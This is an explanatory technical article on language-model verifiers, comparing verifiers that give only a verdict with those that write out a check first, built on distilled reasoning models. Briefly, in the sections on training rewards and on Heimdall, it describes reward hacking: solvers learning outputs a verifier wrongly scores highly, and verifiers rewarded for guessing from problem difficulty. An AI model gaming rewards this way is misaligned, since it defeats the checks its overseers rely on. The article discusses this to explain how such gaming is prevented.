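# Reasoning-distilled models as verifiers: writing out a check versus giving only a verdict

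## What a verifier does and the two kinds of output compared

A verifier is a model that judges whether a candidate answer or solution to a problem is correct. The model that produces the candidate is the solver. The solver and verifier can be separate language models or one model in two roles. The verifier reads the problem and the candidate, then returns its judgement in one of two forms. A verdict-only verifier returns a label such as "correct" or "incorrect", or a single score between 0 and 1, with no written reasoning. A trace verifier writes out its checking, called the verification trace, before giving the verdict. Most papers call verdict-only verifiers discriminative and trace verifiers generative.

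Writing a trace takes time and computing power, so it needs to bring some benefit, usually catching errors that a bare verdict misses. The choice became a practical one for many developers in 2025, when small open models appeared that write long reasoning before they answer.

### One wrong solution, two scores

*Generative Verifiers* (Zhang, Hosseini and colleagues, 2024) gives a good example of the difference. Tim cancels a cable package that costs $60 a month and takes streaming services instead. Netflix costs $10. Hulu and Disney Plus normally cost $10 each, with 20% off for taking both. The task is to work out how much he saves. The candidate solution prices the bundle at $8 (80% of $10), adds $10 for Netflix to get $18, and concludes that Tim saves $42. It wrongly treats $10 as the full price of the two services together, when each costs $10. The bundle therefore costs $16, the new total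 is $26, and Tim saves $34.

The verdict-only verifier scored this solution 0.999, meaning it was nearly certain the solution was correct. The trace verifier checked the solution line by line, marked the $8 price as incorrect, worked out $16, carried the correction through to $34 and answered "No". Its score was 0.0015, the probability the model assigned to "Yes" after writing its check. By default, the paper averages this probability over 32 separately sampled traces, so the example compares a single reading of the solution with many written checks.

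A plausible reason for the gap is that each step in the solution, such as taking eighty percent of ten to get eight, looks correct on its own. The mistake shows only when the verifier goes back to the problem and recalculates the bundle's price, and writing a trace lets the model do that.

One example illustrates the contrast, but only error rates over many problems can show which form is more accurate. The researchers picked this example, and others in the same paper are less clear-cut. On a problem about the equation of a line, the verdict-only verifier gave a wrong solution a score of 0.827, while the trace verifier gave it 0.438, which is correctly below 0.5, but only slightly. On a problem about an ice cream offer, the trace verifier calculated that $6 gets Erin six scoops, then gave the expected answer as four. Its "No" was still correct because the candidate had answered three.

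A verifier can be called "generative" even if it gives only a verdict. Zhang and colleagues trained a simpler model that answers "Yes" or "No" immediately, and they also call it generative because its verdict is an ordinary word from the model's vocabulary. The comparison here depends on whether a model writes reasoning before its verdict, so this model counts as a verdict-only verifier.

### What verifiers are for

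The oldest main use of a verifier is choosing among sampled solutions. A solver that answers the same question many times, with some randomness, will often be right in some attempts and wrong in others. In best-of-N, the solver produces N solutions and the system keeps the one with the highest verifier score. Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues (2021), in *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems*, did this with 100 solutions per problem on GSM8K, their collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems, and got about the same improvement as from a model 30 times larger. With their 6-billion-parameter models, accuracy rose as the number of samples per problem increased to 400 and then fell, probably because a larger pool is more likely to contain a wrong solution that the verifier scores highly.

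Verifiers can also supply the reward in reinforcement learning. The solver attempts problems, the verifier scores the attempts, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. *LLM Critics Help Catch Bugs in Mathematics* (2024) tested the same verifier as both a selector and a training reward. The reward role is more demanding because the solver changes in response to the scores and can learn to produce outputs that the verifier wrongly scores highly, which is called reward hacking. In *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek cited this as a reason for not using neural reward models on reasoning tasks when training R1. It used fixed rules instead, such as matching a final answer or running code against test cases.

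The remaining use is grading and filtering, as in scoring a benchmark, cleaning a training set, or withholding answers that fail a check. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) studied such a filter in *Variation in Verification*. They sampled 64 responses per problem, discarded those the verifier rejected, and measured what share of the rest were correct.

Different mistakes matter in each of these uses. A verifier that selects the best solution has to rank a correct one first, but the order of the rest doesn't matter. A verifier that filters solutions needs a reliable cut-off between acceptance and rejection. A verifier that supplies a training reward needs scores that remain reliable on solutions unlike any it has previously processed.

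### What the verifier judges, and against what

An outcome verifier judges a whole solution, and a process verifier judges each step. Outcome labels are easy to produce where a program can check the final answer, but a solution can reach the right answer by bad reasoning and still be labelled correct. *Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) used step labels, which take more work to produce. Human labellers marked 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to competition mathematics problems. The resulting process verifier estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities into one score, so ten steps at 0.98 each give about 0.82.

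In best-of-100 selection on recent science and mathematics exams, this process verifier picked a correct answer 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for an outcome verifier and 61.3% for a majority vote. The two verifiers had quite different training data, which weakens the comparison, but process verification also outperformed outcome verification in a smaller experiment with matched data.

A verifier can judge steps or whole solutions, and either kind can be built with or without a written trace. *ScalePRM* (2025) specifies three of the four combinations below, and the cable-bill verifier is an example of the fourth, an outcome verifier that writes a trace.

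| | Verdict only | With a trace |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Outcome verifier | "Yes" or "No" for the whole solution | Written check, then "Yes" or "No" |
| Process verifier | A label for each step, then a final verdict | Written reasons before each step's label, then a final verdict |

In practice, the entries in the table's right-hand column overlap. The cable-bill verifier had to judge only the final answer, but it also marked every line in its trace. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) builds on this overlap with a training method that rewards a verifier only for correct verdicts on whole solutions but aims to improve the step-by-step checking in its trace as well.

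It also matters whether the verifier is given the correct answer. Reference-based verification compares a candidate with a known answer. To help build training data, DeepSeek gave its DeepSeek-V3 model the question, the reference answer and the candidate, and asked for a detailed analysis before the label "correct" or "incorrect". So a reference-based verifier can write a trace too, though much of its work is matching the candidate to the reference. DeepSeek found this method effective for short, well-defined answers and much less effective for open-ended writing.

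In reference-free verification, the verifier sees only the problem and the candidate. This is harder than checking against a reference answer, and it is the usual task after deployment, when nobody knows the answer yet. In reference-free tests with 15 models, Zhou and colleagues found that verifiers recognised correct solutions more reliably on easy problems, and that strong solvers' errors were harder to detect than weak solvers' errors. A verifier's accuracy therefore depends partly on which solver produced the solution, and a figure measured on one solver may not apply to another.

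### How to measure a verifier

Suppose a solver answers the cable-bill question ten times. Four solutions reach the correct $34, five make the "each" mistake and reach $42, and one leaves out the discount and reaches $30. The scores below are invented for illustration, and the verifier accepts any solution that scores above 0.5.

| Solution | Final answer | Verifier score | Verdict |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
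| A | $34 | 0.97 | accept |
| B | $34 | 0.88 | accept |
| C | $34 | 0.61 | accept |
| D | $34 | 0.32 | reject |
| E | $42 | 0.91 | accept |
| F | $42 | 0.55 | accept |
| G | $42 | 0.40 | reject |
| H | $42 | 0.22 | reject |
| I | $42 | 0.10 | reject |
| J | $30 | 0.05 | reject |

- **Precision** is the share of accepted solutions that are correct: 3 of 5, or 60%.
- **Recall**, also called the true positive rate, is the share of correct solutions that the verifier accepts: 3 of 4, or 75%.
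- **False positive rate** is the share of wrong solutions that the verifier accepts: 2 of 6, or 33%.
- **F1** combines precision and recall in their harmonic mean, 2 × 0.60 × 0.75 / (0.60 + 0.75), or about 0.67.

Here a "positive" is a correct solution. A system built to detect errors may count errors as positives instead, which changes the meaning of every figure in the list, so it helps to check which convention a paper uses.

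Self-consistency needs no verifier. It picks the most common final answer, which here is wrong: $42 wins by five votes to four. Best-of-10 returns solution A, which is correct. Weighted self-consistency, a hybrid of the two, adds up the verifier scores of the solutions that reach each answer. It picks the correct answer, $34, which totals 2.78 against 2.18 for $42.

A verifier can do well on metrics computed at a threshold and still select the wrong solution. If solution E had scored 0.98 instead of 0.91, precision, recall, F1 and the false positive rate would not change, but best-of-10 would return the wrong answer. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues report both classification accuracy and best-of-N results.

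Precision also depends on how often the solver is correct. If the same verifier, with 75% recall and a 33% false positive rate, checks 100 solutions of which only 10 are correct, it will accept about 7.5 correct ones and 30 wrong ones, and precision drops to 20%. Raising the threshold can improve precision, but it lowers recall. At 0.95, the verifier in the table accepts no wrong solutions but only one of the four correct ones.

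### From trained scorers to reasoning-distilled models

In 2021, Cobbe and colleagues trained GPT-3 models as verifiers that output the probability that a solution was correct. A program had labelled the training solutions by final answer alone. Lightman and colleagues trained a verifier in 2023 to judge individual steps, but it still gave only scores. In 2024, Zhang and colleagues trained verifiers to write out their reasoning before giving a verdict, using fairly short checks written by another model. In 2025, developers began to build verifiers on models that already wrote long reasoning with a good deal of self-checking, and many of those were reasoning-distilled models.

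A reasoning-distilled model is a smaller model trained on the long written reasoning of a stronger one. The best-known are the six that DeepSeek released alongside R1 in January 2025. R1 learned to reason at length largely through reinforcement learning. To train the smaller models, DeepSeek sampled several solutions to each problem from an intermediate version of R1 and kept only the correct ones. It also removed reasoning that was hard to read, such as text that mixed languages. This left about 600,000 reasoning examples, and DeepSeek added about 200,000 on other tasks, such as writing and factual questions.

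DeepSeek then fine-tuned six existing open models on these 800,000 examples, training each to reproduce the text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Four came from Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family, with 1.5, 7, 14 and 32 billion parameters, and two from Meta's Llama 3 family, with 8 and 70 billion. DeepSeek did not apply reinforcement learning to these six models. The smallest, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B, still solved 28.9% of the problems in the 2024 AIME, an American high-school mathematics competition, on a single attempt, compared with 9.3% for OpenAI's much larger GPT-4o. The 32-billion-parameter version solved 72.6%, while a Qwen model of the same size that DeepSeek trained directly with reinforcement learning solved 47.0%.

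These results are old by the standards of late 2026, but the models still matter because most controlled comparisons of trace and verdict-only verifiers use them or other open models from 2025.

The training recipe mainly taught problem solving, and DeepSeek's account of it describes no practice at judging another model's work. The distilled models did pick up a habit of checking their own work. One training example reproduced in *DeepSeek-R1* contains a formula, a remark that it seems too simple, and a second pass over the derivation before the solution continues. The examples average about 5,400 tokens. A distilled model asked for a verdict on someone else's solution will therefore tend to write a long trace unless its developer trains or forces it to answer at once.

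## How each kind of verifier is trained and how its verdict is read

Verifiers differ in where the score comes from and in whether the model writes out reasoning first. The score can come from an added component that outputs a number or from the probability that the model gives to a word such as "yes". These two choices are easy to confuse because the labels "discriminative" and "generative" usually imply both. A typical discriminative verifier has an added component and writes no reasoning, while a typical generative one writes reasoning and a verdict word, but other combinations exist.

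### Scoring heads and verdict tokens

A language model converts the text it has received so far into a long list of numbers called a hidden state. Its last layer, the language-modelling head, turns the hidden state into one raw score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. A formula called the softmax then turns the logits into probabilities that add up to 1. To build a verifier with a scoring head, developers remove this last layer and fit a small one that outputs a single number. To use a verdict token, they leave the model as it is, ask whether the solution is correct, and look up the probability of "yes" as the next token. Most compare "yes" only with "no" and ignore the rest of the vocabulary:

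score = P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no))

This fraction equals σ(z_yes − z_no), where z_yes and z_no are the two logits and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A verdict token is therefore much like a scoring head that the model already has, made from what it learned about the two words. A new head starts with random weights and gives meaningless scores until it is trained, but a verdict token can be read before the model is trained as a verifier.

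Either read-out can be used with or without a trace. The simpler "Yes" or "No" model that Zhang and colleagues trained has a verdict token and no trace. The discriminative verifier they compared it with also takes its score from a token, by applying the logistic function to the logit of one reserved vocabulary token. *MM-RLHF* (2025), on models that handle images as well as text, combines a trace with a scoring head. The model writes a critique, and the head then computes a number from the question, the response and the critique. The training loss is the sum of a loss for the wording of the critique and a loss for the score.

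### A verdict-only verifier that ranks solutions

The standard way to train a verdict-only verifier is with binary cross-entropy. If r is the verifier's score and y is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one, the loss is

−[y log r + (1 − y) log(1 − r)]

For a wrong solution, only the second half of the loss counts. The loss is then 0.01 for a score of 0.01, 0.69 for a score of 0.5, and 6.9 for the 0.999 that the verdict-only verifier gave to the wrong cable bill, so confident mistakes dominate the training signal. *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2025) used this loss to build outcome verifiers on several of the R1 distillations, with one label per solution.

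Montgomery, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Budget-Aware Test-Time Scaling via Discriminative Verification*, trained their verifier to rank solutions instead of labelling them. They started from DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B and replaced its language-modelling head with a two-layer scoring head. The verifier processes a solution in one pass and outputs one number. This adds only about 2% to the computation needed to produce 32 solutions with a 32-billion-parameter solver.

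The researchers built the training data from 32,000 problems in NuminaMath, a public collection that ranges from school exams to olympiads. They gathered one response to each problem from each of ten reasoning models: R1, its six distillations, another small model, DeepScaleR-1.5B-Preview, and two releases of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. A program compared the final answers with the reference answers. The researchers dropped problems that closely resembled their test questions, as well as every problem on which all ten responses were right or all ten were wrong, since such a group has no correct response to rank above an incorrect one. They trained on 11,420 groups of responses, going through the set once.

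The loss compares every correct response with every wrong one:

L = −(1 / (|P| × |N|)) × Σ (i in P) Σ (j in N) log σ(r_i − r_j) + (λ/2) × E(r²)

- r_i is the number that the scoring head gives to response i. It can be any number, positive or negative.
- P is the set of correct responses in the batch and N is the set of wrong ones. |P| and |N| are their sizes, so the fraction in front turns the double sum into an average over pairs.
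- σ(r_i − r_j) is the probability that response i outranks response j under the Bradley–Terry model, a formula from 1952 for paired comparisons.
- E(r²) is the average squared score, and λ, set to 0.01, controls how heavily it counts.

The ten cable-bill solutions in the previous section, four correct and six wrong, would give 24 pairs. A pair adds 0.13 to the sum if the correct solution scores two points higher than the wrong one, and 2.13 if it scores two points lower.

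The first term depends only on differences between scores, so adding 100 to every score would leave it unchanged. The second term is meant to keep the scores near zero. An individual score therefore has no fixed meaning under this loss. That is fine for best-of-N, but anyone using this verifier as a filter would need labelled examples to find a cut-off. Cross-entropy, by contrast, trains the score to behave like a probability.

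A reasoning model produces a long stretch of private reasoning, enclosed in thinking tags, and then a tidy solution. Montgomery and colleagues deleted the reasoning in both training and use, so their verifier receives only the solution. On held-out problems with solvers of four sizes, a second verifier that received the full reasoning did worse with best-of-N and with both methods they tried for combining scores with voting. They take this to mean that the reasoning adds more noise than signal. It may also be hard for a 1.5-billion-parameter model to condense many thousands of tokens of false starts into one number, in which case a larger verifier might do better. The experiment does not separate the two explanations.

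Deleting the reasoning can also leave the verifier with little to check. Shi and Jin (2025), in *Heimdall*, deleted it to keep a trace verifier's input clean and short, and found that the remaining solution was sometimes a single sentence leading to an answer. They expect fuller write-ups to make verification easier.

### Verdict-only verifiers that score each step

A process verifier gives a score at the end of every step. Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), of Alibaba's Qwen team, describe a common design in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They split solutions at blank lines and placed a two-layer scoring head on the model, as Montgomery and colleagues later did. The head reads the hidden state at the last token of each step, so one pass over the solution yields all the step scores. The loss is again binary cross-entropy, computed at each of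 those tokens. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) also describes a version that classifies each step as correct, neutral or incorrect.

The Qwen team removed every step after the first mistake from the training data, because it is unclear what "correct" means for a step that builds on an error. Lee and colleagues did the same for their step verifiers.

The step scores must then be combined into one score for the solution. Lightman and colleagues multiplied them, Lee and colleagues took the lowest, and others take the last. Suppose a verifier gives 0.30 to a faulty step in the middle of a solution and 0.98 to each of the nine other steps. The product is 0.25, the minimum is 0.30, and the last score is 0.98. The last score would be lower if the verifier also marked down the steps after the fault. In their tests, Lee and colleagues found only marginal differences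 between these rules, with the minimum slightly ahead.

The choice of labels matters more. Human step labels are expensive, so many developers estimate them by letting a solver finish the solution from each step. The Qwen team ran eight completions per step and, in one version, labelled a step correct if any of the eight reached the right answer. On ProcessBench, a test of finding the first wrong step, a verifier trained on 860,000 examples labelled by such completions scored 40.1. Labels from a larger language model on the same solutions raised the score to 46.5, and 264,000 human-labelled examples raised it to 56.5. (ProcessBench combines accuracy on flawed solutions with accuracy on sound ones in a harmonic mean, and calls the result F1.)

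The completions give poor labels because they measure how likely a solver is to reach the right answer from a given step, not whether the step is valid. A strong solver can recover from a wrong step, and a weak one can make a mistake after a right one. The Qwen team improved the labels by keeping only the solutions where the completions and the larger model agreed on the location of the error. This left about 40% of the data, and a verifier trained on it did about as well as one trained on all the larger model's labels.

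A step classifier can also use verdict tokens. In *Process Reward Models That Think*, Khalifa, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) trained R1 distillations with binary cross-entropy to give high probability to "+" after a correct step and "−" after a wrong one. Their trace verifier, ThinkPRM, beat this verdict-only counterpart in most tests with about 1% of the step labels.

### Switching off the reasoning of an existing model

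A developer can also get a verdict-only verifier without any training, by preventing a reasoning model from reasoning. In *Reasoning's Razor*, Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) did this with QwQ-32B, K2-Think and the 32-billion-parameter Qwen distillation of R1. They started each model's output with an empty pair of thinking tags, so the model continued as though it had finished thinking.

To get a score, they appended the start of a structured answer, stopping just before the label, and read the logits of the two permitted labels. They normalised the two probabilities to sum to 1. One task was to label text "Safe" or "Unsafe", and the other was to label an answer "PASS" or "FAIL" depending on whether a source document supported it. With reasoning switched on, they let the model finish its trace before appending the same text and reading the same logits.

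This comparison keeps the weights and the read-out the same and changes only the trace, but it handicaps the verdict-only side. A reasoning model has had plenty of training at answering after a long trace and perhaps little at answering without one, so empty tags can put it in an unfamiliar situation. Montgomery and colleagues avoid this problem because they trained their verifier for the single pass it performs. The two kinds of verdict-only verifier can therefore lead to different conclusions about what a model can judge without writing.

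### Training a verifier to write its check

For a trace verifier, the simplest method is imitation. The developer collects written checks that end in the right verdict and trains the model to reproduce them. Zhang and colleagues used the same loss that developers use for ordinary fine-tuning of language models:

L_SFT = −Σ (t = 1 to T) log p(y_t | x, y_1, …, y_(t−1))

Here x is the input, which consists of the problem, the candidate solution and the instruction to verify step by step. The target y has T tokens. It contains the trace, then the question "Is the answer correct (Yes/No)?", and then the right verdict. The loss is small when the model gives high probability to each target token, given everything before it, and the researchers average it over the training examples. Their full objective has two parts:

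L = L_SFT(verification examples) + λ × L_SFT(correct solutions)

The second part trains the same model to solve problems, with λ setting the balance. Learning to produce correct solutions is meant to help the model recognise them, and vice versa. A verdict-only verifier with a replaced head can't share training as directly, because it no longer has the layer that writes text.

This loss gives the verdict no extra weight, so in a 1,000-token trace the final "Yes" or "No" is just one of 1,000 terms. Nearly all of the training teaches the model to write checks like the examples, and any improvement in the verdict has to come largely through the check. The quality of the example traces is therefore important, and developers have spent much of their effort filtering them.

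Zhang and colleagues had a language model, Gemini 1.0 Pro, write the traces used to train their grade-school mathematics verifier. When they only asked Gemini to check a solution and kept the traces with the right verdict, the traces were poor, because a random guess gets the verdict right half the time. They improved the traces by also showing Gemini a reference solution that reached the correct answer, which made errors easier to locate. The verifier itself was given no reference solution in training, since it would not have one in use.

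The trained verifier's score is the probability of "Yes" after its trace, as in the cable-bill example. Another trace for the same solution can lead to another score, so Zhang and colleagues sample K traces, v_1 to v_K, and average:

score = (1/K) × Σ (k = 1 to K) p(Yes | problem, solution, v_k)

Four traces might give 0.99, 0.98, 0.02 and 0.97, for an average of 0.74. The third trace either contains a mistake or includes something the others missed, and the average reflects the disagreement in both cases. Zhang and colleagues call this method majority voting, although it averages probabilities rather than counting votes. Lee and colleagues, who built trace verifiers on R1 distillations, used 16 traces in mathematics and 10 in other subjects, compared with 32 in the cable-bill example. Running a verdict-only verifier again doesn't help, because the same input gives the same number each time.

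### Why untrained distilled models verify badly

Khalifa and colleagues tested whether the R1 distillations, which already write long reasoning and check their own work, can verify solutions when simply asked for a verdict. They used the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, with about 1,000 solutions in each, and asked for a "yes" or "no" in a marked box at the end. On the part drawn from OlympiadBench, the 1.5-billion-parameter distillation had an F1 of 5.0, compared with 39.1 for random guessing. The 7-billion model reached 44.8 and the 14-billion model 72.8.

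A program could not extract a verdict from 51% of the smallest model's outputs or from 13% of the 14-billion-parameter model's. Khalifa and colleagues found several causes. Some models tried to solve the problem themselves and boxed their own answer, which is what their training had mostly rewarded. Others kept reconsidering until they ran out of tokens, or repeated the same passage indefinitely.

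In one example, the 14-billion-parameter model had to check a solution about an infinite continued fraction. It found a faulty multiplication in the sixth step and wrote that everything from there on was flawed. That was enough for a verdict, but the model went on to work out the fraction's value. Its algebra gave the square root of 2, which is right, but a rough numerical estimate gave 2.414. It then started over with new definitions, reached the same equation and the same conflict, and began again.

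In general, longer traces were more likely to be inaccurate. The 14-billion-parameter model's accurate traces were mostly under 3,000 tokens, while its inaccurate ones were concentrated between 7,000 and 8,000, near the limit.

Missing verdicts only partly explain the smallest model's F1 of 5.0. Nearly half of its outputs were readable, so it also judged badly when it did reach a verdict. The wording of the prompt also had a large effect, so any single score for an untrained model as a verifier partly reflects the prompt. QwQ-32B-Preview, an early release of the Alibaba model, scored 50.6 when asked for a single verdict, 65.4 when asked to find the first wrong step before ruling, and 40.1 when asked to label every step.

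### How ThinkPRM repairs these failures

Khalifa and colleagues repaired most of this with 1,000 training examples. They made the examples as follows.

1. They took problems and partial or complete solutions from PRM800K, the human-labelled set that Lightman and colleagues had collected.
2. They asked QwQ-32B-Preview to criticise each step, mark it "correct" or "incorrect" in a box, and stop at the first mistake. They sampled four traces for each solution.
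3. They discarded any trace that lacked a readable label for some step, and any trace in which even one label disagreed with the human one. About a fifth of the traces passed.
4. They discarded traces longer than 4,096 tokens, to avoid teaching the model to ramble, and kept a rough balance between correct and incorrect solutions.
5. They removed whatever followed the last step's label, put the boxes into one format, and enclosed the trace in thinking tags. The examples end with the question "Is the solution correct?" and its answer.

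The final set has 1,000 traces with about 8,000 step labels and an average length of 1,037 tokens. Humans labeled the steps but wrote none of the criticism, so the filter checks only the labels that each trace arrives at.

With so few examples, training the 1.5-billion-parameter model took only about half an hour on four graphics cards. To score a solution, the researchers let the trained model write up to 8,192 tokens. They then insert the words "Is the solution correct?" and compute P(yes) / (P(yes) + P(no)). Inserting the question guarantees a score even if the trace has not reached a conclusion.

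The results on the OlympiadBench part, before and after training, were these:

| Model | F1 before | F1 after | Unusable outputs before | Unusable outputs after |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 5.0 | 76.3 | 51.4% | 1.4% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | 44.8 | 73.4 | 18.2% | 1.1% |
| R1-Distill-Qwen-14B | 72.8 | 87.3 | 13.3% | 2.3% |
| QwQ-32B-Preview | 50.6 | 73.1 | 7.9% | 15.1% |

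The smallest model gained 71 points here and 70 on the other part, where it went from 5.4 to 75.7. A thousand examples are unlikely to have taught it much new mathematics, so it could probably already follow and check many of these solutions, and training taught it to do so when asked, keep the check short and finish with a verdict. Its slight lead over the 7-billion-parameter model after training also suggests this.

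QwQ-32B-Preview improved by more than 20 points after training on a selection of its own traces, so a model can improve without a better teacher. Some of that gain did not require training, since asking for the first wrong step had already raised its score to 65.4. It was also the only model that produced more unusable outputs on this part after training. Khalifa and colleagues trained it by adjusting only a small set of added weights (LoRA), and they think full training would probably fix the problem.

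ThinkPRM's recipe does not depend on human labels. When the researchers filtered the 1.5-billion-parameter model's training traces against automatic step labels, estimated from completions, it scored 75.8 and 76.5, practically the same as with human labels. The Qwen team, however, found that labels of this kind badly hurt a step classifier. The difference may be that a classifier is trained on every wrong label it receives, while ThinkPRM keeps a trace only if QwQ's judgement and the automatic label agree on every step. The Qwen team adopted a similar agreement filter to fix the problem.

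### Whether to filter by steps or by the final verdict

Requiring a trace to match every step label discards most of the traces. Zhang and colleagues used a simpler filter, keeping any trace with the right final verdict. Khalifa and colleagues compared the two filters on the 1.5-billion-parameter model. From the same source, they obtained 65,000 traces with the step filter and 128,000 with the outcome filter. As a verifier, the model trained on the step-filtered set was clearly better at guiding a search for solutions to competition problems.

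This is probably because a trace can reach the right verdict by luck. It may contain an objection to a sound step, miss the real error and still end with the correct verdict that the solution is wrong. An outcome filter keeps this trace, and the model learns to imitate it.

Lee and colleagues came to a different conclusion outside mathematics. They trained both kinds of trace verifier across 14 subjects, including law, and the one that judged whole solutions, with outcome filtering, did better than the one that judged steps. Their two verifiers also differed in what they had to write, so this does not repeat the ThinkPRM test. In mathematics, where they had human step labels, they did not find this reversal.

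When Lee and colleagues moved beyond mathematics, a language model supplied the step labels, with more mistakes than human labellers would make. The strict filter also began to favour short solutions. If a trace agrees with the label on each step 95% of the time, it matches every label in a ten-step solution about 60% of the time, but in a forty-step solution only about 13% of the time. The verifier is therefore trained on few long solutions, which are common on hard problems. Lee and colleagues found this shift in their training data and attribute much of the step verifier's weakness to it.

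Reasoning models often make an error and then correct it, so a step verifier that stops at the first mistake also rejects these solutions even when their final answers are right. Step filtering therefore seems worth using where step labels are reliable and solutions are fairly short, and less so as labels become less reliable or solutions get longer.

### Training by reinforcement learning

Training a verifier by imitation requires good traces written in advance, while reinforcement learning requires only correct verdicts to score against, which a program can produce in bulk wherever it can check a final answer. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (2026) describes how developers of trace verifiers have generally moved from imitation to direct preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of better and worse outputs, and more recently to reinforcement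 learning with checkable rewards.

Heimdall, a verifier from the Chinese company ByteDance, is an early example. Shi and Jin say only that they started from a reasoning model, which Montgomery and colleagues identify as DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-32B. In training, the verifier receives a problem and a solution, writes a trace of whatever length and content, and ends with the line "Answer: 1" for correct or "Answer: 0" for incorrect. The reward is

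R = 1 if the verdict matches the label, and −1 if it does not.

The proximal policy optimisation (PPO) algorithm then adjusts the model in limited steps to make high-reward outputs more likely. The reward does not depend on what the trace contains, so a check that finds the true error and one that guesses correctly both earn 1. Like an outcome filter, this method does not distinguish between them. With PPO, though, the model gets many attempts, and guessing will not earn a high average reward if the training problems are well chosen.

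Shi and Jin therefore chose their training problems carefully. They took competition problems from the web, had the 32-billion distillation solve each one 16 times, and labelled the solutions by final answer. Then they removed every problem whose solutions were all right or all wrong. If easy-looking problems always come with correct solutions and hard-looking ones with wrong solutions, a verifier can earn its reward by judging how hard the problem looks, without reading the solution. When Shi and Jin left these problems in, the verifier was less accurate than one trained without them, and the gap widened as training went on. Montgomery and colleagues later made a similar cut for a different reason, which was that a ranking loss has nothing to compare when all the solutions are right or all are wrong.

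Training raised the model's accuracy at judging solutions to 2024 AIME problems from 62.5% to 94.5%. The starting score was worse than the roughly 70% a verifier would have got by approving every solution, since the solver gets about that share of the problems right (67.0% in tests by Montgomery and colleagues, 72.6% in DeepSeek's). In fewer than 20 steps of reinforcement learning, the model surpassed OpenAI's o1-mini, which scored 80.9% on the same test without special training. The traces did not get steadily longer during this early phase, but they did later, as accuracy rose slowly towards its final level. The model may have first learned to carry out the task, much as ThinkPRM's models did from their 1,000 examples, and only then learned to check more thoroughly.

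The 94.5% is somewhat inflated, because Shi and Jin used the 2024 AIME to choose which version of the model to keep. On the 2025 AIME, a fairer test, they report 90.1% accuracy on solutions by DeepSeek-R1 and 89.9% on solutions by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, close to the figure for the solver that had supplied the training data. So the verifier had not simply learned patterns specific to one solver's solutions.

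Heimdall gives a verdict of 1 or 0, and Shi and Jin use that digit directly instead of the token's probability. They sample many traces for the same solution, then either take the majority verdict or average the ones and zeros to get a graded score. With 64 traces per solution, the majority verdict was correct about 97.5% of the time on the 2024 problems and 96.0% on the 2025 ones. The model repeated most of the remaining errors from trace to trace, so more sampling could not remove them.

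## How much accuracy the trace adds and on which tasks

### Why writing can help a model check

Almost all current language models are transformers, which pass text through a fixed stack of layers, each working on the output of the layer below. A model with 48 layers can therefore do at most 48 sequential steps of computation before it outputs a token, and a verdict-only verifier has to reach its verdict within those 48 steps. A trace verifier writes its check one token at a time and reads each token back in before producing the next. Each token gives it another 48 steps, so it can do up to 48,000 over a trace of 1,000 tokens.

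A verdict-only step verifier does more total computation on longer solutions, because it processes every token it reads. It processes those tokens in parallel, so the number of sequential rounds stays the same. Khalifa and colleagues describe such verifiers as using a fixed amount of computation, which is true only of the sequential rounds.

*The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (Merrill and Sabharwal, 2023) analyses in theory how writing intermediate tokens before answering changes which problems a transformer can solve. Earlier work had shown that a transformer that answers immediately can't solve certain simple problems once the input is long enough, such as deciding whether a path connects two points in a network, or following a simple machine through a long series of state changes. Merrill and Sabharwal proved that writing first removes this limit, but only if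 the model writes enough. If the number of written tokens grows with the logarithm of the input length, the model gains little. If it grows in proportion to the input length, the model can follow any finite-state machine. If it can grow as a polynomial of the input length, the model can solve exactly the problems an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. The proofs rely on widely believed conjectures about computation and on a slightly generalised transformer.

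These results apply more directly to solving than to checking. A solver that answers at once has to do the whole derivation in one pass, while a verifier usually gets the derivation in writing. It can compare every line with the lines before it at the same time, because checking one line doesn't require the result of checking another. One pass may be enough if the solution spells out every step. It is less likely to be enough if the solution leaves work out, like the one-sentence solutions that Shi and Jin were sometimes left with after deleting the solver's reasoning. It may also fail if the verifier needs a number that the solution never mentions, such as the true price of the streaming bundle in the cable-bill example. The proofs also concern what a network could compute, not what it learns in training, so only experiments can settle how much a trace helps.

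### Training one base model both ways

Khalifa and colleagues made the closest comparison on a reasoning-distilled model. They built ThinkPRM and a verdict-only verifier on the same base model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-14B. They trained the verdict-only verifier on all 712,000 step labels in PRM800K, and ThinkPRM on 1,000 written checks that agreed with about 8,000 of those labels.

On the two hardest parts of ProcessBench, ThinkPRM had an average F1 of 86.5, ahead of the twin. The researchers also trained the twin on smaller amounts of data, from 1,000 labelled solutions upwards, and it needed far more labels than ThinkPRM for the same improvement. In further tests, the two verifiers compared as follows:

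| Test | Number of problems | ThinkPRM compared with its twin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Judging OmniMath solutions, with repeated re-checking | 200 | 15 F1 points ahead |
| Best-of-N on GPQA physics (PhD-level multiple choice) | 86 | 8 points ahead, about 7 questions |
| Best-of-N on LiveCodeBench (programming) | 200 | 4.5 points ahead, 9 problems |
| Best-of-N on MATH-500 (competition mathematics) | 100 | Level or ahead at every N |

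The 15-point lead combines the benefit of writing a check with the benefit of repeating it. Khalifa and colleagues measured this lead while making ThinkPRM recheck its own verdict, for up to four rounds in all, by inserting phrases such as "Let me double check". The twin cannot use extra rounds.

The physics and programming leads were measured on few problems. If the selected answers are right about 60% of the time, an accuracy measured on 86 questions has a standard error of about 5 points. The physics lead also seems to come from the largest pools, of 32 solutions, where the twin's accuracy dropped substantially.

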